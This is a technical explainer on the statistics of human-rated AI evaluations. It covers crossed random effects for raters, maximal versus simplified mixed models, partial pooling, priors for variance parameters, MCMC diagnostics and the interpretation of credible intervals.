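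*Correcting Fixed Effect Standard Errors When a Crossed Random Effect was Ignored* (Lai, 2019) derives formulas for the bias in fixed-effect standard errors when an analyst omits one of two crossed factors. For the worked example, the formulas give a standard error of 0.149 without raters, slightly below the 0.153 in the table, because a model that omits raters also underestimates how much participants vary.

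The formulas also cover data that are only partly crossed. Lai measures the departure from full crossing with Cramér's V, which is 0 when every combination of groups is equally common and 1 when one factor is nested in the other. In a Scottish dataset on pupils, schools and neighbourhoods have a V of 0.875, since neighbours tend to go to the same schools. Leaving neighbourhoods out of the model therefore does less harm than it would if each neighbourhood's pupils were spread evenly over the schools, because the school term absorbs much of the neighbourhood variance. The raters and participants in the worked example have a V of about 0.17, and evaluations that spread raters evenly over participants will usually have a similarly low value. This is good design because it lets the model separate the two factors, but it also means that the participant term will absorb little of the rater variance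 if the analyst leaves raters out.

### How many terms to include

Because leaving out a term can be so harmful, Barr and colleagues recommend including every term the design allows when the aim is to test a hypothesis fixed in advance. They call this the *maximal* model. It has a random intercept for every grouping factor, a random slope wherever the same person or item appears in both conditions, and correlations between these intercepts and slopes. For example, a correlation would allow for lenient raters seeing smaller differences between systems because they give everything a high score.

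They tested the recommendation on simulated experiments with 24 people and either 12 or 24 items. Each person responded once to each item, and each item appeared in both conditions. The variances of the intercepts, slopes and residual were drawn for each experiment from between 0 and 3, so slopes were usually substantial. They ran 100,000 experiments for each combination of settings. When there was no real effect, models with intercepts only produced false positives in 44 percent of experiments with 12 items and 50 percent of those with 24. The maximal model's rate was about 6 percent in both cases. Adding items made the intercepts-only model worse because its standard error shrank while the differences between the 24 people stayed just as large.

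This was a common mistake at the time. Barr and colleagues looked at 20 recent papers in one psychology journal that used mixed models. Six used only random intercepts, six didn't say which random effects they used, and three used the maximal model.

In *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) reply that the maximal model can reduce statistical power. They simulated 50 people responding to 20 items in both conditions, 2,000 responses in all. The real effect was 25 milliseconds, and the residual standard deviation was 300 milliseconds. In the case least favourable to the maximal model, the slopes had no variance, so the intercepts-only model was correct. Over 10,000 simulations, the maximal model detected the effect 36.4 percent of the time and the intercepts-only model 45.5 percent. The maximal model also had fewer false positives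 than intended, because it allowed for variation in slopes that didn't exist.

| Simulation | Model | False positives | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barr and colleagues: 24 people, 24 items, slopes usually large | Intercepts only | 49.8% | 53.1%* |
| | Maximal | 5.6% | 59.1%* |
| Matuschek and colleagues: 50 people, 20 items, no slopes | Intercepts only | 5.1% | 45.5% |
| | Maximal | 3.0% | 36.4% |

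*After correcting for the excess of false positives.

Matuschek and colleagues propose starting with the maximal model and removing one term at a time, stopping when a removal makes the fit significantly worse. In further simulations, they gradually increased the standard deviation of the slopes from 0 to 120 milliseconds. The model chosen by this procedure had more power than the maximal model at standard deviations up to about 40 milliseconds. Its false positive rate was somewhat above 5 percent, but not much above the maximal model's highest rate.

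The two sets of results are compatible because they describe different populations. In the simulations by Barr and colleagues, the slope variance was on average as large as the residual variance. Matuschek and colleagues chose slopes that would be hard to detect, and at 40 milliseconds the slope variance is less than 2 percent of the residual variance. Even slopes that small matter, because by the arithmetic used for the worked example, a model with intercepts only would give a false positive about 12 percent of the time.

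The choice of model for an AI evaluation should therefore depend on how much raters and participants are likely to differ over the comparison. In the worked example, the variance of raters' tastes is half the residual variance of a single score, which is far closer to the conditions that favour the maximal model. The wide gaps between the four raters in the audiology study suggest that such differences can be large in practice, though the language of the cases may explain part of them. LaHuis, Jenkins and colleagues found in *The Effects of Misspecifying the Random Part of Multilevel Models* that leaving out a slope that varies distorts standard errors more than including one that doesn't.

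Using the data to choose which terms to keep has another problem. Researchers plan studies to detect differences between conditions, and seldom to detect differences between people. Barr and colleagues point out that a test will therefore discard some real variation, especially in small studies. In the worked example, a test at the 5 percent level would miss the variation between participants about half the time. A higher threshold helps, and the two sides nearly agree on one. Matuschek and colleagues used 20 percent for removing terms, and Barr and colleagues suggest a similar level for analysts who can't fit the maximal model and have to build up from a simpler one.

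For a comparison of two systems, keeping the slopes is usually manageable because each grouping factor needs only two variances and a correlation. *Parsimonious Mixed Models* (Bates, Kliegl and colleagues, 2015) shows that the number grows quickly with the number of conditions. With k combinations of conditions, each grouping factor needs k(k + 1)/2 variances and correlations. An evaluation with two systems, two languages and a choice of text or voice has eight combinations. If every participant and every rater covered all eight, the maximal model would need 36 variances and correlations for participants and another 36 for raters. An evaluation with 12 raters could not estimate the rater variances and correlations with any accuracy.

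Bates and colleagues demonstrate the problem on an experiment with 56 people, 32 items and eight combinations of conditions, which Barr and his co-authors had analysed with a maximal model. The software produced plausible-looking estimates for all 72 quantities, but the eight ways in which people could differ in the model amounted to only four distinct ones, and the eight for items to five. Bates and colleagues reduced the 16 variances to three without a significant loss of fit. The extra terms had not changed the conclusions about the experimental conditions, but their individual values meant very little.

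When a model is too complex, the order in which terms are removed matters more than how many are removed. In simulations by Barr and colleagues, dropping the correlations between intercepts and slopes left the false positive rate at about 6 percent, the same as for the maximal model, while dropping the slopes raised it to 44 percent or more. An evaluator simplifying a model should therefore remove the correlations first, then perhaps the slopes for conditions that aren't part of the main question, and keep the slopes for the difference between systems. *ManyBabies 3*, a study of infant learning across many laboratories, followed a similar procedure. It started with every random effect for the infants and the most important ones for the laboratories, then removed the theoretically less important effects first when the software failed to find a stable solution.

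Bayesian fitting makes such failures less common. Matuschek and colleagues note that a maximal model will usually produce an answer in a Bayesian analysis, but they question whether fitting one with too many terms makes sense even then. Bates and colleagues add that vague prior assumptions don't supply information missing from the data. A Bayesian analysis also doesn't make up for missing slopes. In five simulations, *The Importance of Random Slopes in Mixed Models for Bayesian Hypothesis Testing* found that Bayesian models without random slopes often gave very strong evidence for an average effect that didn't exist. Including the slopes largely removed the problem.

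## What is partial pooling, and what happens with only a few raters?

*Partial pooling* means estimating each group partly from its own data and partly from the other groups' data, with weights that depend on how informative each source is. A hierarchical model does this for raters by treating their tastes as draws from one distribution, which it estimates from all their scores. The weights depend on how much raters differ, and a study with only three or four raters provides little evidence about that.

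### Three estimates of one rater's taste

Suppose one rater in the worked example gives an average score of 1.35, a full point above the overall mean of 0.35. The rater may like system A more than most people do, or may have happened to see pairs in which A did well. An analyst could estimate this rater's long-run average in three ways:

- *Complete pooling* ignores who gave which score and uses the overall mean, 0.35, for every rater.
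- *No pooling* treats each rater as a separate problem and uses the rater's own mean, 1.35.
- Partial pooling uses a value in between.

The formula for partial pooling is

estimate = overall mean + weight × (rater's own mean − overall mean)

weight = rater variance / (rater variance + remaining variance / number of ratings)

The rater variance in the example is 0.30. If all other variation counts as noise, the remaining variance is 1.70. A rater with 15 ratings then gets a weight of 0.30/(0.30 + 1.70/15) = 0.73, and the estimate is about 1.08. With only 3 ratings, the weight is 0.35 and the estimate is about 0.70. Both estimates are closer to the overall mean than the rater's own average is, an effect statisticians call *shrinkage*.

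The weight also equals n/(n + 5.67), where n is the number of ratings and 5.67 is 1.70/0.30. Partial pooling therefore has the same effect as adding between five and six scores, all equal to the overall mean, to the rater's own. These extra scores pull the estimate toward the mean much more when the rater has given 3 scores than when the rater has given 15. The full model would give a slightly higher weight, because other raters scored the same pairs and their scores help to show whether A really did well in them.

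| Method | Estimate from 15 ratings | 95% interval | Estimate from 3 ratings | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 1.35 | 0.69 to 2.01 | 1.35 | −0.13 to 2.83 |
| Partial pooling | 1.08 | 0.51 to 1.64 | 0.70 | −0.17 to 1.56 |

These intervals treat the overall mean and the variances as known.

Shrinkage is particularly useful when an evaluator compares raters with one another, perhaps to decide who needs more training. Twelve raters form 66 pairs, and some differences will look large by chance. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, simulated eight groups whose true differences were small relative to the noise. Without pooling, at least one comparison was statistically significant in 47 percent of the simulations, and only 63 percent of the significant comparisons had the right sign. With partial pooling, the figures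 were 5 percent and 89 percent. However, partial pooling lets an analyst make far fewer claims about individual groups.

### Why some intervals narrow and others widen

Statisticians recommend partial pooling because it makes estimates for individual raters more precise, with narrower intervals than no pooling gives, as in the table above. They also recommend hierarchical models because complete pooling makes the interval for the overall mean too narrow, and partial pooling widens it.

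In the worked example, the standard error rises from 0.105 to 0.186 when the model allows for differences between raters. This increase, rather than the narrower intervals for individual raters, guards against overstated certainty in a comparison of two AI systems.

No pooling doesn't protect it either, because it treats the 12 raters as fixed. Its standard error is √(1.70/180) = 0.097.

Both effects arise because a rater's scores resemble one another. The weight on a rater's own mean equals the number of ratings times the intraclass correlation, divided by the design effect. Here the weight is 15 × 0.15/3.1 = 0.73. The more alike a rater's scores are, the more information they give about that rater and the less they give about raters in general.

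More data can therefore make the overall mean less certain. Gelman and colleagues demonstrated this with data from a programme for premature and low-birth-weight infants that ran at eight sites. They used resampling to enlarge the sample at one site from 138 children to 300, keeping that site's estimated effect the same. The larger sample strengthened the evidence that the effect really varied between sites, which increased the uncertainty about the overall mean.

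### From batting averages to eight schools

The statistician Charles Stein proved that letting one group's data affect another group's estimate can reduce the total error, even when the groups have nothing to do with each other. In 1961, he and James published a simple shrinkage rule for estimating three or more averages at once. Its expected total squared error is lower than that of the separate averages, whatever the true values are.

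Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, used a version of the rule to predict 18 baseball players' batting averages for the rest of the 1970 season from their first 45 attempts. After a transformation that gave every average roughly the same noise, the players differed only slightly more than they would have by chance. The rule therefore gave a player's own record a weight of 0.21. The total squared error fell from 17.56 to 5.01, and the estimates improved for 15 of the 18 players.

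Roberto Clemente's estimate got slightly worse. He had hit .400, the rule reduced this to .290, and he went on to hit .346. Efron and Morris had chosen him because he was an unusually good hitter, but the rule ignored his earlier seasons and treated him like any other player. Shrinkage lowers the total error but can make some individual estimates worse. The same problem arises with raters when the evaluator knows something relevant about one of them, for example that the rater helped to design system A. The model should include such information where possible.

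The best-known example of partial pooling in Bayesian statistics comes from Rubin (1981), *Estimation in Parallel Randomized Experiments*. Eight schools ran separate experiments on coaching for the SAT, an American university entrance test with sections scored from 200 to 800. School A's estimated gain was 28 points with a standard error of 15, while the other estimates ranged from −3 to 18. The physicist Phil Price (2014) explains on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog that taking 28 at face value ignores the smaller effects of seven similar courses, while using the average of about 8 for every school assumes that different teachers and pupils made no difference. In the version Gelman and colleagues report, partial pooling gives school A a gain of 11 points with a standard deviation of 8.

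Price had met the same problem in his work on radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. In Minnesota counties with more than 100 measurements, typical levels ranged from 83 to 136 becquerels per cubic metre. The highest typical level, 500, came from a county where the survey had measured only two homes. A hierarchical model reduced that county's estimate to 192, which was still above the level in the typical county.

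### When the estimated spread is zero

When an analyst estimates the rater variance from the data, the estimate can turn out to be zero even when raters do differ.

Raters' averages vary partly because their tastes differ and partly because of noise. With 15 ratings per rater, the averages in the example should have a variance of about 0.413, of which 1.70/15 = 0.113 is noise. A standard estimate of the rater variance subtracts this noise from the observed variance of the averages. If the observed variance is less than 0.113, the result is negative and the software sets the estimate to zero. With 15 ratings per rater, this would happen in about 1 percent of studies with 12 raters and about 24 percent of studies with three.

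*Avoiding Boundary Estimates in Linear Mixed Models Through Weakly Informative Priors* (Chung, Rabe-Hesketh and colleagues, 2012) describes a case with ten groups, where the true standard deviation between groups is 0.5 and the noise in each group's average has a standard deviation of 1. The usual estimate of the standard deviation between groups is zero 37 percent of the time. This case is noisier than most human evaluations. In the worked example, it would correspond to raters who give only one or two scores each. But the data from Rubin's eight schools also produce an estimate of zero, and few people would believe that coaching had exactly the same effect in every school.

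When the between-rater variance is estimated as zero, partial pooling becomes complete pooling. Each rater's own mean gets zero weight, and the standard error of the overall mean no longer includes variation between raters, even if the published table still lists a random effect for raters.

If three raters each judged all 60 pairs in the worked example, the correct standard error would be 0.349, with most of the uncertainty coming from the choice of raters. In about 6% of such studies, the estimated rater variance would be zero and the calculated standard error would fall to about 0.147. The 95% intervals from those studies would contain the true preference only about 59% of the time. Three raters who agree closely may share a taste that most people lack, and researchers can't tell this from the agreement alone.

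Chung and colleagues propose a penalty that keeps the estimate of the spread above zero. When the usual estimate is zero, theirs is about one standard error above it, and the penalty matters less as the number of groups grows. According to the published version, *A Nondegenerate Penalized Likelihood Estimator for Variance Parameters in Multilevel Models* (2013), this gives better standard errors than the two usual methods. It still gives a single value for the spread, although data from three raters are consistent with many values.

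A full Bayesian analysis uses all of the plausible values. It starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution for the spread before the data are taken into account, and combines it with the data to get a *posterior*, the distribution afterwards. As a simplified example, suppose the posterior for the study with three raters gave equal probability to three standard deviations for raters' tastes:

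| Standard deviation of raters' tastes | Standard error of the overall mean |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.147 |
| 0.55 | 0.349 |
| 1.00 | 0.596 |

Averaging the three variances and taking the square root gives an overall uncertainty of 0.41. The analysis allows for the possibility that raters don't differ, without assuming it.

### Choosing a prior for the spread

The choice of prior can noticeably change the result when there are only three to five raters, whereas any reasonable prior gives much the same answer when there are many. With few raters, even some priors that look neutral influence the result. Gelman (2006) compared several common choices using the eight schools dataset in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*.

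Data can never rule out a spread of zero between groups, because noise could explain any observed differences. A prior that is uniform on the logarithm of the standard deviation gives the range from 0.1 to 1 the same probability as 0.01 to 0.1, 0.001 to 0.01, and so on without end. Nearly all of its probability lies next to zero, where the data can't contradict it, so the posterior is not a valid probability distribution.

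A popular alternative was the *inverse-gamma* prior on the variance, with both parameters set to a small number such as 0.001. Analysts liked it because it made the computation easy, and it appeared in the examples for Bugs, then a standard program for Bayesian analysis. It is closely related to the logarithmic prior. Gelman found that it produced a sharp peak near zero in the eight schools example. The results also depend on which small number the analyst chooses.

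Gelman recommends starting with a uniform prior on the standard deviation itself. This worked well with eight schools but badly when he kept only the first three, because the posterior included standard deviations far too large to be believable on the SAT scale. With one or two groups, this prior doesn't give a valid posterior.

For fewer than about five groups, Gelman suggests a *half-Cauchy* prior. Its density is proportional to 1/(σ² + A²), where σ is the standard deviation between groups and A is a scale the analyst chooses. The density is highest at zero and falls slowly, with half the probability below A. For the three schools, he set A at 25, somewhat higher than he expected σ to be. This removed most of the unrealistic values and left the plausible range mostly unchanged. Polson and Scott (2012), in *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter*, also argue that the half-Cauchy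 should replace the inverse-gamma as the default.

The choice makes a large difference in a small version of the worked example. Suppose three raters give 15 scores each, and their averages vary exactly as much as noise alone would be expected to make them vary. The usual estimate of the spread is then zero, although the true standard deviation is 0.55. If the remaining variance is known to be 1.70, the three priors give these results:

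| Prior | Median of the posterior for the standard deviation | Probability that it is at least 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse-gamma, both settings 0.001 | 0.17 | 14% |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 0.75 | 0.29 | 24% |
| Uniform | 0.54 | 50% |

The uniform prior gives the median closest to the truth here, but it assigns an 11 percent probability to standard deviations above 3, which are impossible on a scale from −3 to +3. With so few raters, an analyst should base the scale of the prior on what is known about similar ratings, and report whether the conclusion changes under another reasonable prior.

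Gelman's objection to the inverse-gamma applies mainly when the spread may be close to zero, which is hard to exclude with few raters. For data in general, the case against the inverse-gamma is weaker. *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021) compared it in simulations with the half-t, a family that includes the half-Cauchy. Half-t priors usually gave less biased estimates of the standard deviation, but the inverse-gamma gave shorter intervals with generally similar coverage.

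A half-Cauchy prior on the spread protects against an estimate of zero only if the software averages over the posterior. Chung and colleagues point out that the prior's density is highest at zero, so a program that reports only the most probable value of the spread can still return zero.

When a model has several variance components, Gelman suggests giving their standard deviations a shared half-Cauchy prior and estimating its scale from the data. This partially pools the standard deviations. In his example, a type of agricultural experiment with nine components, it mostly removed implausibly large values. This report's worked example has only three components besides the residual, so it would provide much less information for estimating a shared scale.

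### What three raters can show

A prior can exclude absurd values, but it can't make up for having too few raters. The next table shows what we could learn from a study if every rater gave enough scores for us to know their tastes exactly. It assumes an observed standard deviation of 0.55 in those tastes and uses no prior information.

| Raters | 95% interval for the standard deviation of tastes | The overall preference is known to within |
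|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.29 to 3.4 | ±1.36 |
| 5 | 0.33 to 1.6 | ±0.68 |
| 12 | 0.39 to 0.93 | ±0.35 |
| 30 | 0.44 to 0.74 | ±0.20 |

Three raters could thus leave the preference uncertain by more than a point in either direction on a scale from −3 to +3. They can also seem more alike than raters in general are. Even with unlimited ratings from each rater, the observed standard deviation between raters would be less than half the true one in about 22 percent of panels of three, compared with under 1 percent of panels of 12.

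A finding that raters hardly differ therefore needs careful reading. In *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Statistical Programming*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 write programs for 207 tasks in SAS, a language for statistical analysis. Nine raters scored the programs on ten criteria, each worth up to five points. Three raters judged the code, three judged whether it ran, and three judged the output. A model of all 18,630 scores estimated a rater variance of 0.0014 and a residual variance of 2.8027, and Song and colleagues concluded that the raters were highly consistent.

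There is good evidence that these raters were about equally lenient. A variance of 0.0014 means a standard deviation of about 0.04 points. Each rater gave more than a thousand scores, and if the spread was similar in all three groups, a rough calculation puts the upper limit of the standard deviation at about 0.1 points, which is negligible on a five-point scale.

However, the conditions made such agreement likely. The raters trained together beforehand, and quality controllers reviewed the scores and resolved inconsistencies. Some criteria also required little personal judgment, since a program that ran without errors automatically received full marks for running. Raters who choose the more helpful of two conversations would probably differ more.

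Because only one group of three raters scored each criterion, the model would also treat an entire group's leniency as an effect of the criterion. More importantly for comparing AI systems, the model has a random intercept for each rater but no random slope, so it can't show whether one rater favours GPT-4 and another favours Llama.

The model has no term for the task or the individual program, so the residual includes real differences between programs that worked and programs that failed. Its large size therefore doesn't show that the raters agreed, either. Each program received 30 scores, three on each criterion, and the model treats them as independent given the rater, the criterion and the language model.

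The comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 shows the effect. The rater model estimates a difference of 0.061 points per criterion with a standard error of 0.030, which is statistically significant. In the main analysis, Song and colleagues gave each program one total score out of 50. The difference in total scores is 0.61, or 0.061 for each of the ten criteria, but its 95% interval runs from −1.59 to 2.73. Per criterion, that interval is more than three times as wide as the one implied by the rater model's standard error. It may be somewhat too wide, because Song and colleagues do not seem to have accounted for all the language models attempting the same tasks. They based their overall conclusion on this analysis and found no significant difference between the language models' total scores.

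## What does a credible interval say, and how is it computed?

A 95% *credible interval* is a range that contains the unknown quantity with 95% probability, given the data, the model and the prior. For the average preference in the worked example, the full model gives an interval from −0.07 to 0.77 and a probability of about 0.95 that people prefer A. A Bayesian model that treats the 180 scores as independent gives an interval from 0.14 to 0.56 and a probability of 0.9995. Both calculations are correct, but the second model leaves out the participants, pairs and raters.

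### Bayes' rule for the preference model

The model has 97 unknowns: the overall preference β, the 92 participant, pair and rater effects, and four standard deviations. Bayes' rule assigns a probability density to every combination of their values. In words,

posterior = likelihood × distributions of the effects × priors / a constant

In symbols, write y for the 180 scores, p, t and r for the three lists of effects, σ for the four standard deviations, and f(a | b) for the density of a given b. Then

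f(β, p, t, r, σ | y) = f(y | β, p, t, r, σₑ) × f(p | σₚ) f(t | σₜ) f(r | σᵣ) × f(β) f(σ) / f(y)

The likelihood, f(y | β, p, t, r, σₑ), is high when the proposed values come close to reproducing the scores. The next three factors are low when the effects are large compared with their assumed spread, which produces partial pooling. The priors are f(β) and f(σ), and the constant f(y) makes the probabilities add up to one.

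If the analyst knows the variances and gives β a flat prior, the posterior for β is a normal distribution with mean 0.35 and standard deviation 0.216. Otherwise, f(y) is a sum over every combination of values of the unknowns. With only ten values for each unknown, there would be 10⁹⁷ combinations. Algebra removes much of this computation when every distribution is normal, but most other models need a different approach.

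### Drawing samples from the posterior

*Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC) avoids the sum by moving through the possible values and spending time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The simplest version, the Metropolis algorithm, proposes a small random move at each step. If the new values have a higher posterior density, the chain moves there. If their density is lower, it moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new density to the old. If it doesn't move, it records the old values again.

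Suppose the variances are known and the chain is at β = 0.35, the most probable value. The density at 0.60 is 0.51 times the density at 0.35, so the chain accepts a proposed move there 51 percent of the time. It always accepts a proposed move back. Each decision uses only a ratio of densities, so the constant f(y) cancels.

The analyst can estimate a posterior probability by counting the recorded values, called *draws*. Of 4,000 draws from the full model with known variances, about 3,790 should have β above zero, which gives the probability of 0.95 that people prefer A. When the standard deviations are unknown too, each draw contains a value for each of the 97 unknowns, so the analyst can also calculate other quantities from it, such as the share of raters who lean towards B.

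Small random moves explore a large model slowly. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* instead treats the current values as the position of a ball on a frictionless surface that is lowest where the posterior density is highest. The program gives the ball a random push, follows its path in short steps, and proposes its final position as the next set of values. *Sampling the Funnel* (Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida, 2026) reviews the many versions of this method. In the idealised case it describes, doubling the number of unknowns multiplies the work by four for random moves but only by about 2.4 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The popular *No-U-Turn Sampler* is a version that chooses the length of each path automatically, stopping when the path begins to double back.

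### Checking the draws

The first draws depend on where the chain started, and the program is still adjusting its step size while it makes them, so analysts discard them as *warm-up*. They also run several chains from different starting points, because a single chain can look stable while stuck in one part of the posterior. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a UK AI Security Institute framework for analysing AI evaluations, uses the No-U-Turn Sampler with four chains. Each chain makes 2,000 warm-up draws, then 2,000 to 4,000 that are kept.

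*R-hat* measures whether the chains agree. It is the standard deviation of all the draws together, divided by the typical standard deviation within one chain, and should be very close to 1. The usual version first cuts each chain in half, so that it also detects a chain that is still drifting. Analysts long accepted values up to 1.1, but *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues, 2019) recommends at least four chains and a limit of 1.01. If three chains in the worked example were centred on 0.35 and the fourth on 0.45, R-hat would be about 1.02, which is below the old limit but above the new one. The paper also simulates four chains, one with only a third of the others' variance. The older R-hat did not detect the difference, but the paper's version, which uses the ranks of the draws, did.

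Successive draws are correlated, as scores from the same rater are. The *effective sample size* is the number of independent draws that would give an equally precise estimate. Vehtari and colleagues recommend an effective sample size above 400 and a separate check for the tails, because the ends of an interval are harder to estimate than its centre. With 400 effective draws, the simulation error would be about 0.011 for the posterior mean of β, but about 0.029 for the lower end of the 95% interval.

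This effective sample size differs from the 43 effective scores calculated earlier. Running the program longer produces more draws, but only more people or conversations can add evidence about A and B.

A *divergence* is a warning from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo that the numerical error in a simulated path has become very large, usually because the surface curves too sharply for the step size. Even a few divergences can mean that the chain is missing part of the posterior. Hierarchical models are prone to them because the plausible size of the group effects depends on their spread. For example, if the standard deviation of raters' tastes is 0.05, nearly all the tastes must be within 0.1 of zero, but if it is 1, they can range from −2 to 2. The posterior is therefore shaped like a funnel that narrows as the spread shrinks, and steps that suit the wide part are too large for the neck. A chain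 that never enters the neck misses the small values of the spread and so overestimates how much raters differ.

Betancourt and Girolami (2013), in *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Hierarchical Models*, tried two older samplers on a funnel with 100 group effects. After 2,500 iterations, neither had covered the range of the spread. A *non-centred parameterisation* often helps. Instead of drawing each rater's taste rₖ directly, the program draws a standardised value zₖ and calculates

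rₖ = σᵣ × zₖ, zₖ ~ Normal(0, 1)

The model is the same, but the prior for zₖ no longer depends on σᵣ, so the prior has no funnel. Betancourt and Girolami found that this non-centred form works best when each group has little data. When a group has plenty, the data largely determine rₖ, so changing σᵣ forces zₖ to change too. In the worked example, the non-centred form is a natural choice for the pairs, which have three scores each. The original form may work as well or better for the raters, who have 15 each.

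None of these checks tests whether the model is right. A model with no rater term has no funnel for raters, so it may well pass them more easily than the full model does. *Simulation-based calibration*, which Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida recommend for hierarchical models, is a more thorough check of the computation. The analyst draws true parameter values from the prior, simulates data from them, fits the model, and repeats this many times to see whether the posteriors are systematically off. But because the simulated data follow the model, this check can't reveal whether real raters differ in a way the model ignores.

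### Two kinds of 95% credible interval

An *equal-tailed* interval leaves out 2.5 percent of the posterior probability at each end. To compute it from 4,000 draws, the analyst sorts them and removes the 100 lowest and 100 highest. A *highest density interval* is the narrowest range that contains 95 percent of the probability. The two are the same when the posterior is symmetric with a single peak, as it roughly is for β.

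Equal-tailed and highest density intervals can differ noticeably for a standard deviation. Suppose the posterior for the spread of raters' tastes is highest at zero and falls exponentially, with a mean of 0.4. The 95 percent equal-tailed interval runs from 0.01 to 1.48, and the highest density interval from 0 to 1.20. The equal-tailed interval leaves out zero, even though zero is the most probable value, because a standard deviation can't be negative and 2.5 percent of the probability must lie below the interval. The same would happen with any such posterior, so an equal-tailed interval with a lower limit above zero is no evidence that raters differ.

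### What the 95 percent refers to

A 95 percent credible interval has a 95 percent probability of containing the unknown quantity, given the observed data. For a confidence interval, the 95 percent is only how often the procedure produces intervals that contain the true value. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) quotes Jerzy Neyman, who developed the theory of confidence intervals in the 1930s. Neyman asked whether the same probability applies to an interval already calculated, and wrote that the answer was "obviously in the negative".

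Morey and colleagues show the difference with a lost submarine 10 metres long, whose rescue hatch is in the middle. Two bubbles rise from random points along its length. Each is equally likely to come from either side of the hatch, so the stretch between them contains the hatch half the time and is a valid 50% confidence interval. But if the bubbles surface more than five metres apart, they must have come from opposite sides, so the interval contains the hatch. If they surface 10 centimetres apart, the probability that the hatch lies between them is only about 1% under a flat prior. In both cases, 50% is a poor description of the probability that the interval contains the hatch, even though the procedure is right half the time.

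For a simple average, confidence and credible intervals usually agree. Stephens (2023), in *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers*, explains the statistician Leonard Savage's result that the usual 95% confidence interval is also a 95% credible interval if the estimate is normally distributed with a known standard error and the prior is nearly flat over the plausible values. Under these conditions, the full model's interval from −0.07 to 0.77 can be read as either a confidence interval or a credible interval.

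Under the same conditions, the posterior probability that the true preference has the opposite sign from the estimate equals the one-sided p-value. A probability of 0.95 that people prefer A is therefore weaker evidence than it may sound, because it corresponds to a two-sided p-value of 0.10, which most researchers would not call significant. An equal-tailed 95% interval lies wholly above zero only if the probability is more than 0.975.

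If the true preference were drawn from the analyst's prior and the data from the analyst's model, 95 percent credible intervals would have an average coverage of exactly 95 percent across studies. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) distinguishes this average from coverage at each possible true value. Coverage at a particular value can be above or below 95 percent. For example, suppose the prior for β is normal with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5, so that it favours small differences, and the standard error is 0.216. Coverage is then about 97 percent if the true preference is zero, 90 percent if it is 1.0, and 80 percent if it is 1.5.

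The prior has less influence as data accumulate. According to *The Bayesian Way* (2025), Hartigan proved in 1966 that the gap between a credible interval's coverage and its stated probability shrinks at least as fast as 1/n in large samples. But in a study like the worked example, n is closer to 12, the number of raters, than to 180, the number of scores. The result also assumes that the model is correct, and more data can't fix a model that leaves out the raters.

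### A Bayesian analysis can be just as overconfident

The next table shows three Bayesian analyses of the worked example, with known variances and a normal approximation. The last column replaces the flat prior with the sceptical one just described.

| Terms in the model | 95% credible interval, flat prior | Probability that A is preferred, flat prior | Probability that A is preferred, sceptical prior |
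|---|---|---|---|
| No groups | 0.14 to 0.56 | 0.9995 | 0.9994 |
| Participants and pairs | 0.05 to 0.65 | 0.989 | 0.986 |
| Participants, pairs and raters | −0.07 to 0.77 | 0.947 | 0.93 |

The first model, which has no groups, gives the same answer as an ordinary t-test on 180 independent scores, and its interval has the same coverage, about 66 percent. The second model matches a t-test on the 20 participants' averages. With a flat prior, the chance that people actually prefer B is about 1 in 2,200 under the first model, 1 in 90 under the second and 1 in 19 under the full model. The sceptical prior hardly changes the first model's answer, because under that model the data are strong enough to outweigh it.

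Even the full model's figure treats the variances as known. An earlier table showed that data from 12 raters are compatible with a standard deviation of tastes from about 0.39 to 0.93. The probability that A is preferred would be 0.97 at the lower value and 0.87 at the higher one. Replacing the normal distribution with a t distribution with 16 degrees of freedom roughly approximates the effect of averaging over such values. It widens the interval to between −0.11 and 0.81 and lowers the probability to 0.94. The exact figures would depend on the data and the prior.

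Researchers sometimes call this probability the *probability of superiority*, but the same phrase can mean the chance that A does better in a single comparison. In the worked example, the probability that the average preference favours A is about 0.95, but the probability that a newly recruited rater would lean towards A is only 0.72, and the probability that a single new score would favour A is about 0.60, ignoring ties. A developer who reports "a 95 percent probability that A is better" should say which of these probabilities is meant.

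### Why overlapping intervals don't settle a comparison

When raters score the systems separately, papers often show an interval for each one, and readers check whether the intervals overlap. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, writes that this "does not answer the question" of which system is best. Two results can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. If each has a 95% error bar of ±1.0 and the errors are independent, the margin for the difference is √2 × 1.0, or about 1.41, so results between 1.41 and 2.0 apart differ significantly although their bars overlap. Nicholls (2016), in *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2*, informally polled scientists about pairs of results with such bars, and most assumed that overlap meant no significant difference.

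Repeated ratings make the overlap rule even less useful, because raters' leniency widens each system's interval but cancels in the difference. Suppose the 12 raters score A and B separately, their leniency has a variance of 0.50, and nothing else raises or lowers both systems' scores. If A averages 4.75 and B 4.25, the results are:

| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
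| A's average score | 4.75 | 0.235 | 4.29 to 5.21 |
| B's average score | 4.25 | 0.235 | 3.79 to 4.71 |
| A minus B | 0.50 | 0.216 | 0.08 to 0.92 |

The first two intervals overlap by almost half their width, yet the probability that A is better is 0.99. The analyst gets the posterior of the difference by subtracting B's average from A's within each draw, then summarises the results. Shuffling one system's draws first would remove the correlation between the two averages and raise the standard error of the difference to 0.33.

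### What a claim of equivalence needs

To claim that two systems are equivalent, an evaluator has to state a range of differences too small to matter, called the *region of practical equivalence*, and then show that the true difference probably lies inside it. It isn't enough that the credible interval for the difference includes zero. Luettgau and colleagues read complete overlap, where one system's interval lies inside the other's, as equivalence, but uninformative data can also produce very wide intervals that overlap completely.

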